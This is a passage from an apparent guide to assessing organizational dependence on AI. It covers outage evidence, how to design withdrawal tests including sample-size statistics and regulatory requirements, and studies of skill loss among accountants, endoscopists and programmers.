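| Sandwich transactions during outages | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.03 |
| Liquidations during outages | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

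An address is an account on the ledger, and one operator may have several. The number of addresses releasing a new program fell by about a third on the day of the disruption and again two days later. Wu attributes the first drop to the outage delaying programs in final testing, and the second to it delaying programs that were still being written.

The release figures come from a statistical model in which each extra hour of disruption multiplies releases by the same factor. A ratio of 0.67 for eight hours is equivalent to a fall of about 5% per hour. For the average disruption in the registry, about 3.6 hours, the model gives a fall of about 17%.

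On day three, releases rose above normal, which looks like catching up, but the interval includes 1 (no change from normal), so the rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with an interval from 31% below to almost no change. Some of the missing programs may have been released later or not at all.

Two checks support the link to AI. The fall remained after Wu allowed for cloud outages on the same day, and the same operators kept releasing other kinds of programs at nearly their usual rate (0.94, interval 0.84 to 1.05). But the result depends on which supplier failed. In a separate hourly analysis, releases fell to 0.68 of normal when OpenAI was down, but showed no clear fall when outages at all 17 suppliers were taken together (0.96, interval 0.67 to 1.38). These developers may have relied mainly on OpenAI. Wu cannot confirm this, because the ledger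 does not show which supplier an operator used or whether they switched to another.

Meanwhile, arbitrage and sandwich programs kept trading at close to their normal rate. This makes sense because Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every twelve seconds and a competitive program has to react within milliseconds, while a request to an AI model over the internet takes several seconds. Base, a second blockchain that Wu studied, was a small exception. Arbitrage there fell to 0.95 of normal during OpenAI outages (from 0.91 to 0.99), although it did not change across outages at all suppliers.

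It remains unclear whether liquidations depended on AI. They fell to a quarter of their normal rate during outages, which would suggest that the running programs needed AI after all. In a larger sample that included later outages, the rate was 0.51 times normal, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.51. Liquidations are possible only when collateral loses value, so they come in bursts, and the outages may have coincided with calm markets. In some comparisons, the drop began hours before the AI failed. But there were about half as many liquidations during outages as in the same hours one day earlier, though that interval (0.17 to 1.43) also includes no difference. Wu concludes that settling the question would require an independent measure of how many liquidations were possible.

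The claims office can avoid this problem by recording how many claims arrive as well as how many it settles. The number settled would be misleading by itself if a storm brought in 500 claims on the day of an outage, or if a public holiday brought in 20.

Many organizations have the same split between building and running. A bank might use an AI model to write the rules for its payment checks, while ordinary software applies them. Payments would continue through an outage, so an assessor who looked only at payments would find no change. But the bank would have lost the ability to rewrite its rules quickly, which might not matter until criminals found a way around them. The assessor should count new releases and rule changes for several days after an outage, and give building and running separate entries in the register. Each needs its own M and T, since a bank might tolerate two weeks without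 new rules but only a few hours without payments.

### The evidence from 2023

Earlier studies used the first interruptions to ChatGPT, when models were weaker and use was lighter than today. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much an organization would lose now, but their methods and disagreements are still useful.

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during eight ChatGPT outages that occurred in trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article for Singapore Management University (SMU), reports that the outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and that the researchers searched the news for other services failing at the same time. Chong puts the fall in volume at roughly 10% of the average level, while another SMU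 article on the same outages gives roughly 6%.

Trading volume started to fall only about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. The researchers infer that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, since volume would have dropped at once if it had been placing their trades. An assessor who looked only at the first half hour would have missed the effect. The study is good evidence that investors had adopted ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the market depended on it, because the market kept working with somewhat less trading.

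A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against it on privacy grounds. Two groups of researchers used public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere in Europe, and they reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They found no overall change in output, although Italian developers became less likely to close issues (logged bugs and requests). Less experienced developers produced more, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's faulty answers may have been slowing them down.

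Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks before, during and after the ban. Developers' output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Novices' output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced developers' output did not change significantly.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing, arguing that four days is too short to see effects on software projects. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show falls of 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, and the first week, with the largest fall, includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently. One counted developers' contributions, while the other mainly recorded whether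 a developer was active on a given day, though it reports similar results from counts. None of these differences clearly explains why novices did worse in one study and better in the other.

Neither study measured a complete loss of AI. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped in Italy within days of the ban. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available, although Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that developers switched to it in large numbers. An assessor will face the same problem when staff use personal accounts during an outage. The output ratio then measures the loss of one supplier and should not be recorded in the register as W.

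The stock market results point to a much larger effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed firms during the ban. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. The researchers saw no notable reversal in the two months after ChatGPT came back, although prices should have recovered if the 9% had reflected only a few weeks of lost output. They suggest that investors remained worried about regulation. Share prices reflect such expectations as well as current production, so they are weak evidence of whether the firms could work without ChatGPT.

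The same researchers' comparison of financial analysts is a better example for an assessor to follow. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they report that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Since the firms were the same, news about them cannot easily explain the difference. When one AI supplier fails, an organization whose offices use different suppliers can similarly compare the office that lost its model with one that kept it.

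### From a three-hour outage to a three-month loss

How much a short outage reveals depends on T. A three-hour outage fully tests a payment service that can tolerate only two hours below its minimum, because the service either stays above M, gets back there within two hours, or fails. The claims office has a T of five working days, so a three-hour outage cannot show whether it would stay within its limit. Even without catching up that afternoon, the office would have settled 214 claims on the day of the outage, well above its minimum of 150.

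The office's recovery is also misleading because it depended on the assistant coming back. The office cleared its backlog of 86 claims in two days by settling 43 more than usual each day. After five full days without the assistant, it would be 1,225 claims behind and would need nearly six weeks to catch up at the same pace. If the assistant did not return, the backlog would keep growing by 245 claims a day.

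A long loss could be better or worse than a short one suggests. Staff might relearn old methods, and managers would have time to hire people or find another supplier. But staff working through a growing backlog get tired, some customers leave, and tasks done only at the end of a quarter come due. The support agents' gains might fade over months without suggestions, and new agents would not acquire them in the same way. The weekly estimates from the Italian ban show no steady trend in either direction, so they give little help in choosing between these possibilities. The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 lasted 19 days, far short of three months.

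An outage also doesn't measure R unless someone tried the fallback. In the example, the claims office got its assistant back because the supplier repaired it, and nobody tried to bring in a second model or borrow handlers. The office can now change the basis for W in its register from "estimate" to "one three-hour outage, 22 claims settled by hand", but it still doesn't know how long it would take to recover by changing supplier.

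## Running a planned test without the AI

A withdrawal test is a planned period in which staff do real or realistic work without the AI and somebody measures the result. It takes far more effort than reading the records of an outage, but the organization can choose the date, the length, the people and the cases. It can also try out a fallback that nobody used in the outage because the supplier fixed the fault first.

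### Deciding what to test

The claims office has to decide whether to test what happens when its supplier withdraws or when it has no AI at all. In the first case, it turns off both the assistant and the scanner, because they use models from the same developer, but handlers may use any other AI they can get. In the second, it turns off all AI tools.

The office should write down M and T before the test starts, because a manager who learns that the office can settle only 55 claims a day will be tempted to decide that 50 would have been enough. The office also needs to define a serious error in advance, for example paying the wrong person or paying an amount that is off by more than a tenth.

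*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) lists five things a stress test must specify before anyone can interpret its result: the function to protect, the baseline, the challenge, the period of observation, and the measures that explain how people responded. A claims office might test how well it settles claims against a baseline of 300 a day with the AI, by removing all AI for five working days and logging what handlers do instead.

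### Choosing the form

| Form | What happens | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Managers and handlers talk through the loss of the AI, hour by hour | Nothing directly, but it finds missing passwords, contacts and decisions nobody owns | Opinions about W replace a measurement |
| Parallel run | Some handlers settle copies of past claims by hand | Speed and errors per handler, at no risk to claimants | Handlers know that nothing depends on their answers |
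| Partial withdrawal | Some handlers or some claims go without the AI in the live service | Speed and errors under real conditions | Colleagues who still have the AI can help |
| Full withdrawal | The whole service runs without the AI | W, R and the backlog for the service as a whole | Customers bear the cost if it goes badly |

It makes sense to start at the top of the table and stop once the answer is clear. A discussion exercise takes a morning and may be enough to reveal that nobody can open the policy database except through the assistant.

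A full withdrawal would be a mistake for the 12-handler office, because the outage already showed that W is far below M. Three days without the assistant would add 735 claims to the backlog, which would take 17 working days to clear at the pace of the office's last recovery. A full withdrawal is easier to justify at the second claims office, which has 33 handlers. Its estimated W of 152 is too close to the minimum of 150 to tell whether the office would meet it, and only a full withdrawal would show whether 33 people working by hand at the same time overload the supervisors who sign off their settlements.

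The main harms from a test in a live service are late decisions and wrong ones. A supervisor can check each settlement made without the AI before the office pays it, and record any error before correcting it. This protects the claimant and supplies the data on quality. Staff should keep using the AI for urgent claims, such as one from a family forced out of its home by a fire. The office then has to report how many claims it exempted, because the test result covers only the rest.

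Some AI systems are themselves a safety check, such as a model that gives a second reading of medical scans. Removing one for a test could lead to a missed diagnosis. A safer test follows the design of the studies that Liu reanalyzes, in which a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. The hospital records each doctor's reading before the doctor sees the AI's, and every patient still benefits from the AI. Doctors may take less care over a first reading when they know another is coming, so the test could understate how well they read scans alone.

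### Assigning claims and blocking substitutes

If handlers choose which claims to settle by hand, they will probably choose easy ones. Software should randomly assign each claim to be settled with or without the AI when it arrives, before any handler has seen it. Large and small claims should be randomized separately so that the claims settled with and without the AI have a similar mix of sizes. Having every handler work with the AI on some days and without it on others is better than having half the office give it up, because a difference between two groups of handlers might only reflect who was in them.

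The office should then count each claim in the group the draw assigned it to, even if the handler gave up on it or secretly used an AI model on it. Dropping the abandoned claims would make W look better than it is. Giving up may be common. In a reading experiment with 168 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who lost access to AI after working with it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more.

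The test has to exclude other AI tools as well as the assistant, because handlers may have personal accounts, and search engines and office software now include AI features. The IT department can block the known services on the office's network and log attempts to reach them. These attempts show where in the work people miss the AI most. The department can't block personal phones, so the manager has to ask people not to use them and promise not to punish anyone who admits to using one. The test should also leave out files that the assistant read beforehand.

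### How many claims the test needs

One day at 55 claims is enough to show that the smaller office cannot reach 150. A test of quality takes longer because errors are much rarer than settled claims.

Suppose handlers make a serious error in 4% of claims with the AI, and the office wants to know whether the rate doubles to 8% without it. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are really the same (the 5% level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The standard formula for the number of claims in each group, or arm, is:

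claims per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.04 and 0.08, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 claims per arm.

| Rise in the error rate | Claims per arm | Days of the office's whole unaided output |
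|---|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 34 |
| 4% to 8% | 550 | 10 |
| 4% to 10% | 280 | 5 |
| 4% to 12% | 180 | 3 |

The arm with the AI takes less than two days. The arm without it takes ten days, or twice T, at the office's full manual output. A full withdrawal that stayed within the tolerance could detect a rise only if it reached about 10%.

The office could instead have two handlers work without the AI each day, in rotation. They would settle about 9 claims a day between them and need 60 working days to reach 550. The office's daily output would fall from 300 to about 259, well above the minimum, though it would need some spare capacity to avoid a growing backlog. A parallel run on past claims also takes 120 days of handlers' time. It is safer for claimants but loses more work, because the handlers repeat 550 past claims instead of settling new ones.

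A parallel run can use fewer claims because the office already knows how the past claims turned out with the AI and can compare the two results claim by claim. If half of the claims that go wrong with the AI also go wrong by hand, about 390 are enough. The office can also reduce the number by comparing the unaided error rate with a fixed limit. If it has decided that more than 4% is unacceptable, about 235 claims give it an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 8%, and it can settle those in just over four days. A fixed limit is better suited to judging dependence, because unaided work has to meet a standard and need not match the AI. But without a comparison arm, a week of unusually hard claims would look like poor work.

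These figures assume that errors are independent. That assumption fails if the office assigns each handler to only one arm, because one careless person then affects dozens of claims in that arm. With 46 claims per handler and a correlation of only 0.02 between errors by the same person, the office would need 1 + 45 × 0.02, or 1.9, times as many claims. Having every handler work in both arms avoids most of this increase.

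A short test that finds no significant rise in errors is weak evidence that errors did not rise. If the office processes 55 claims with a true error rate of 8%, it would expect to see four or five errors but could easily see two.

### Measuring the result and knowing when to stop

The office should record claims settled, serious errors, time per claim, the backlog and overtime every day. Overtime matters because staff could not sustain an output that requires eleven-hour days.

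Liu proposes two measures of loss relative to performance before the disruption. One is the largest drop, and the other is the average shortfall over the whole period, which distinguishes a brief dip from a lasting collapse. Recovery time is how long performance takes to return to a chosen fraction of its earlier level. Liu uses 90% in an analysis of chess players whose AI advice suddenly got worse.

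M is a better reference point than earlier performance for judging dependence. Suppose the 33-handler office runs a full withdrawal and settles 120, 140, 150, 165 and 170 claims on five successive days. Relative to its usual 300, the deepest fall is 60%, the average shortfall is 50%, and the office never gets near 90% of normal. Relative to an M of 150, the deepest fall is 20%, the average shortfall is about 5%, and output is back at the minimum on the third day. If T is five days, the office has stayed within its limit. The test also leaves a backlog of 755 claims.

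The plan should include the stopping rule and the name of the person who can apply it. This office might stop if a serious error reaches a claimant, or if output is still below 150 at the end of the third day, which leaves two days of T in reserve. Before the test begins, somebody should check that the assistant can be switched back on and will accept the files that handlers worked on without it. The office should not stop early just because the results look convincing, since checking them daily and stopping at the first significant difference makes a false alarm much more likely.

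### When people decline to work without the AI

A manager can instruct staff to take part in a test, but a researcher has to find volunteers. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem with its second study of software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began the second in August 2025, when coding agents were becoming common.

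METR had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. For the ten developers from the original study, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

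METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some work never entered the study. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger than estimated. A withdrawal test with the same gaps would overestimate W.

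METR judged that developers' refusals to participate in its repeat study affected a minority of developers and tasks, so the refusals don't prove that developers can no longer work without AI. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

The refusals are also ambiguous. A developer may decline because they can't do the task, because it would take much longer without AI, or because the pay doesn't make up for the tedium. METR attributes the change mainly to developers expecting a larger speedup from AI, and thinks its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking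 an Uber. Both could apparently still do the work, so the refusals are better evidence that developers dislike working without AI, or find it too slow, than that they can't do it.

An office can still depend on the AI even if every member of staff can do every task without it, because the work may take too long. If it took ten times as long, the office would fall below most minimum levels of output. When someone declines to work without the AI, the assessor should ask how long the task would take by hand, then arrange for somebody to do a few such tasks and time them.

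METR listed several possible redesigns, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed task. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back tasks but would deter more of them from joining. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse but also means the design can't measure W. An organization could use it to measure how much worse its backup model is.

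### Ten people, four days

The closest published example of a withdrawal test in ordinary office work is a diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 11 frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four consecutive working days, and excluded one who did not follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were university students, whom the researchers count as knowledge workers. The others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Participants could install browser extensions to block AI if they found it hard to abstain. They wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model.

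Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and some changed their schedules or worked overtime. Several gave up tasks or postponed them until after the study. Participants also lowered their standards. For example, one graduate student stopped polishing emails to a professor. Some asked other people for help, and two found this more useful than a model.

All ten said that using language models had held back their skills, but other workers may disagree. Even a random sample of ten would be unanimous about one time in twenty if 26% of all such workers disagreed. This sample was not random, because the researchers had selected people who used the models often and depended on them. The study also had no comparison group and did not measure output or quality, so it can't show how much work people lost. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people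 had reorganized their work around AI, and warn against treating them as evidence of lost skill.

A study this small can show which reactions to look for. People may postpone work or lower their standards, so the test should track the backlog and check quality. Since people in the study misjudged how long tasks would take, the claims manager should write down a prediction of W before the test. If the measured W is far lower than predicted, the continuity plan probably relies on the wrong number.

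One participant, an undergraduate, said of coding assignments, "I don't think I can do it at all without it." None of METR's developers described anything so close to inability. But the student would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Voluntary tests are likely to miss the people and periods with the strongest dependence.

### What financial rules require

In *Operational resilience* (2022), the Prudential Regulation Authority tells British banks and insurers to test regularly whether they can stay within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The tests should concentrate on response and recovery rather than prevention. Firms may use paper-based assessments, simulations or tests on live systems, and those that change their operations more often should test more often. They can make a scenario harder by removing more resources or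 removing one for longer. The claims office could start with a day without the assistant and work up to a week without either the assistant or the scanner.

The PRA also expects firms to include scenarios in which they think they will exceed the tolerance. The board must then judge whether that failure is acceptable and be able to explain its reasoning to supervisors. The 12-handler office should therefore test the loss of all AI even though it expects to fail. It should use a parallel run rather than switch everything off, because the PRA says testing should not create a material risk of disruption and a parallel run would give the same information about how much each handler can do.

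The European Union's DORA requires financial firms to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Firms will have to judge whether a new version of a supplier's model is such a change. DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to use independent testers for their technology systems, who may be employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest (European Union, 2022). Independence suits a withdrawal test too, so the team that introduced the assistant should not decide which unaided settlements count as errors.

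Article 25 of the European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a set of technical standards under DORA, requires firms to use the tests to challenge the assumptions behind their continuity plans and check whether staff can respond adequately. Where relevant, firms must consider the insolvency or failure of a technology supplier and political risks in its home country. They could base a test scenario on the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Firms must analyze and address any deficiencies they find and report them to their management body.

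Neither set of rules specifically requires a test without AI. A bank could show that it can switch to a second model in time, yet never measure what its staff can do by hand.

To meet the PRA's expectation that firms also test for wrong output, the office would need a test in which the assistant keeps running but gives bad advice. Liu's method compares people's accuracy before and after they see a wrong recommendation. For example, if handlers correctly settle 92 of 100 past claims by themselves, but only 70 after seeing a wrong proposal for each, the bad advice has reduced the number of correct settlements by 22. In Liu's reanalysis of public data, misleading advice reduced accuracy in judgments of both art and skin disease. The test should also include claims where the assistant is right, because otherwise a handler who rejects every proposal would get a perfect score for resisting bad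 advice while losing all the benefit of good advice. The office should use only past claims, so that no claimant is sent a settlement the office knows is wrong.

### How a test can mislead

Most mistakes in test design make an organization look less dependent than it is. One is using volunteers, because people who offer to work without the AI for a week are probably better at it than their colleagues. They are often experienced handlers who settled claims by hand for years. A random draw from the staff list, including recent hires, gives a fairer picture. Testing each person's skills separately can't replace having staff work together without the AI, because it leaves out queues, handovers and supervisors.

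Advance notice has a similar effect. With two weeks' warning, handlers can finish the difficult claims first, reread the manual and save useful text the assistant wrote. A real withdrawal might give them no warning. But a surprise test in a live service is risky, and staff may resent it. A reasonable compromise is to announce the month but not the day, while a few people who know the date make sure supervisors are available.

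Managers tend to schedule tests for quiet weeks, when a failure would do the least harm. The PRA says impact tolerances should apply at peak times as well as in normal circumstances. An insurer that tests in a calm June learns little about how it would cope in the week after a winter storm. If a live test at peak times is too risky, the insurer can do a parallel run in which handlers work through the claims from a past storm week at the rate they originally arrived.

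A short test, like a short outage, can understate dependence because it misses fatigue and end-of-quarter tasks. It also lets people postpone work, as Oh and colleagues' participants did, and a four-day test might end before that work is due. A short test can also overstate dependence, because the first day without the AI is likely to be the worst. If output is still rising on the last day, average output during the test understates what staff could do after a month of practice.

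The past claims that are easiest to collect have complete files and no disputes, so the test should use a random sample of all recent claims, including late and contested ones. Recency matters because, as METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* shows, the benefit of AI on the tasks people did before they had it can differ substantially from the benefit on the tasks they do now. An office that has begun accepting complicated commercial claims since it got the assistant would get a misleadingly favorable W from a set of old household claims.

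The office must also decide what counts as the right answer. If it marks handlers against settlements that the assistant proposed, it will measure agreement with the AI, and a handler who spots the assistant's mistake will lose a point. The office should have reviewers mark both the handlers' and the assistant's settlements without knowing which is which.

Two problems make dependence look worse than it is. Handlers who like the assistant have a reason to do badly in a test that might lead managers to take it away. An office that would call in retired staff or borrow handlers from another branch in a real emergency may not do so in a test. Unless the plan includes those steps, the test measures W but overestimates R.

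## Testing whether staff can still do the work unaided

A withdrawal test measures how much a service can produce without the AI on the days of the test. It doesn't show whether staff are getting worse at the work, or whether newer staff ever learned it. An organization can find out by giving staff short tests of unaided skill and repeating them over the years. It can't rely on staff to report the loss, because people can lose a skill without noticing, as the accountants at one Finnish firm did.

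### What the Finnish accountants had forgotten

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees that also did accounting for other businesses. Part of that work was fixed-asset accounting, which means calculating how much value a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. In Finland, the figure in a company's accounts can differ from the one it reports for tax. An accountant has to track the difference because it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace.

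Specialized software did most of this. The accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated both figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 managers decided to move all accounting to a single system, which lacked these functions. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the old software for over a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer account, says seven years, starting in 2008.

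The accountants now had to do the calculations in spreadsheets, and several times they didn't know how. Their worst mistake was failing to allocate the depreciation differences. The old software had done this automatically, and some of the accountants had never realized that anyone needed to do it. Months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier to trace the missing amounts. The accountants had been free to request features for the new system, but they could not say exactly what they needed. One recalled talk of leaving out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation step.

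Nobody had noticed the problem earlier because the old software almost never made mistakes. The tax office had few questions about the reports, and the accountants could usually copy the answers from the software's output. They rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. Managers had made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but they only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never assessed their skills. That accountant left soon after the decision to replace the software. When the head of the unit, who knew the work well, asked where a number in a tax report came from, she was surprised to be told that it came from the software's report.

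The accountants relearned the work by studying the tax rules, consulting colleagues in other departments, and working backward from the old software's forms and client records. They also wrote manuals, and managers made training compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, more than a year after the decision. An organization whose continuity plan relies on staff relearning a task should therefore be wary of entering an R of a few weeks.

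Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop:

1. The work is a burden, so staff hand it over to the software.
2. The software does it well, and staff become complacent about whether they understand it.
3. They stop following how the work gets done, keeping their knowledge current and checking the results.
4. Their skill declines.
5. Doing the work by hand would now be even more of a burden, so they rely on the software more.

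Because the software improves the firm's performance, managers see little reason to enforce training, and staff pay even less attention to the work.

This explanation rests on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the case can't show how much skill they lost. The software was also not modern AI, and it did one narrow job almost perfectly. Staff might stay more alert around a language model that makes visible mistakes, but a model can also take over far more of their work.

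The case suggests an easy first check: ask staff where a figure comes from and what steps produced it. If they can only name the software, the assessor should test whether they can produce that figure without it before testing other skills.

The software affected the accountants in different ways. One had done the work by hand for years and lost part of the skill. Another started at about the time the software arrived and never learned it. In other workplaces, staff have learned from an AI system and become better at working alone. Testing for each of these effects requires a different comparison.

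| Change | Whom it affects | What to compare today's unaided results with |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Staff who used to do the work without AI | Their own earlier results |
| Skill never gained | Staff who learned the task with AI | Results of earlier recruits with the same experience |
| Skill gained from the AI | Anyone who uses it | Their own earlier results, and the progress of similar staff without AI |

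### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill is the colonoscopy study from the first section, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It used records from four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that highlighted possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

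The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done on days when the AI was off. As reported earlier, the share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies already, so if the effect is real, they lost skill they already had.

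The study was observational, and all four clinics introduced the AI within three weeks of one another, so there was no clinic without AI for comparison. A comparison clinic would have been useful because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older. But the records lacked the reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies, so the adjustment may have missed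 other differences between the patients.

The results from days when the AI was on also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on those days, compared with 28.4% without the AI a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the AI may have failed to make up for the skill the doctors had lost. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

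Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed. The clinic with the highest starting rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the one with the lowest barely changed, from 21.7% to 20.9%. Regression could explain why the highest rates fell most. It would explain the overall fall only if the four clinics' combined rate had been unusually high in the few months beforehand.

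The study drew several letters. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to the critics, three of the study's authors describe it as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

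A later trial found no significant loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The uncertainty interval allows for a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

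Both results could be right, because the studies tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and many did 100 or more colonoscopies in the last phase, which gave them time to regain old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed. The Polish timing is more useful for judging dependence. If a service can tolerate only five days below its minimum, staff's performance in the first week matters more than their average over several months.

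*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese center that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. AI could plausibly cause experts to lose skill, but there is too little evidence to estimate a typical rate of loss that an organization could use in place of its own tests.

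### Learning a task with AI

There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Both groups spent about the same time on the tasks. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%.

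The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding errors in code and explaining them. Shen and Tamkin included these questions because people who supervise AI need that skill to catch its mistakes. They suggest that the group without AI learned more because its members had to fix errors on their own. Most participants had been coding for at least four years, so even experienced staff can fail to gain a skill when their work changes.

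The researchers also watched recordings of participants using the assistant and found six patterns. In three of them, participants asked for explanations or otherwise worked to understand the code, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they left more of the thinking to the AI, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, however, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after a short session with GPT-4o, an older model, so it doesn't measure what happens over months at work.

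*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other trials, some of which found harm and some benefit. Bastani and colleagues gave high school students access to a GPT-4 tutor for math practice. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. In a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

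Some people do gain skill from AI. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. That study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The customer support agents described earlier also seem to have kept what they learned from AI suggestions when an outage made the suggestions unavailable.

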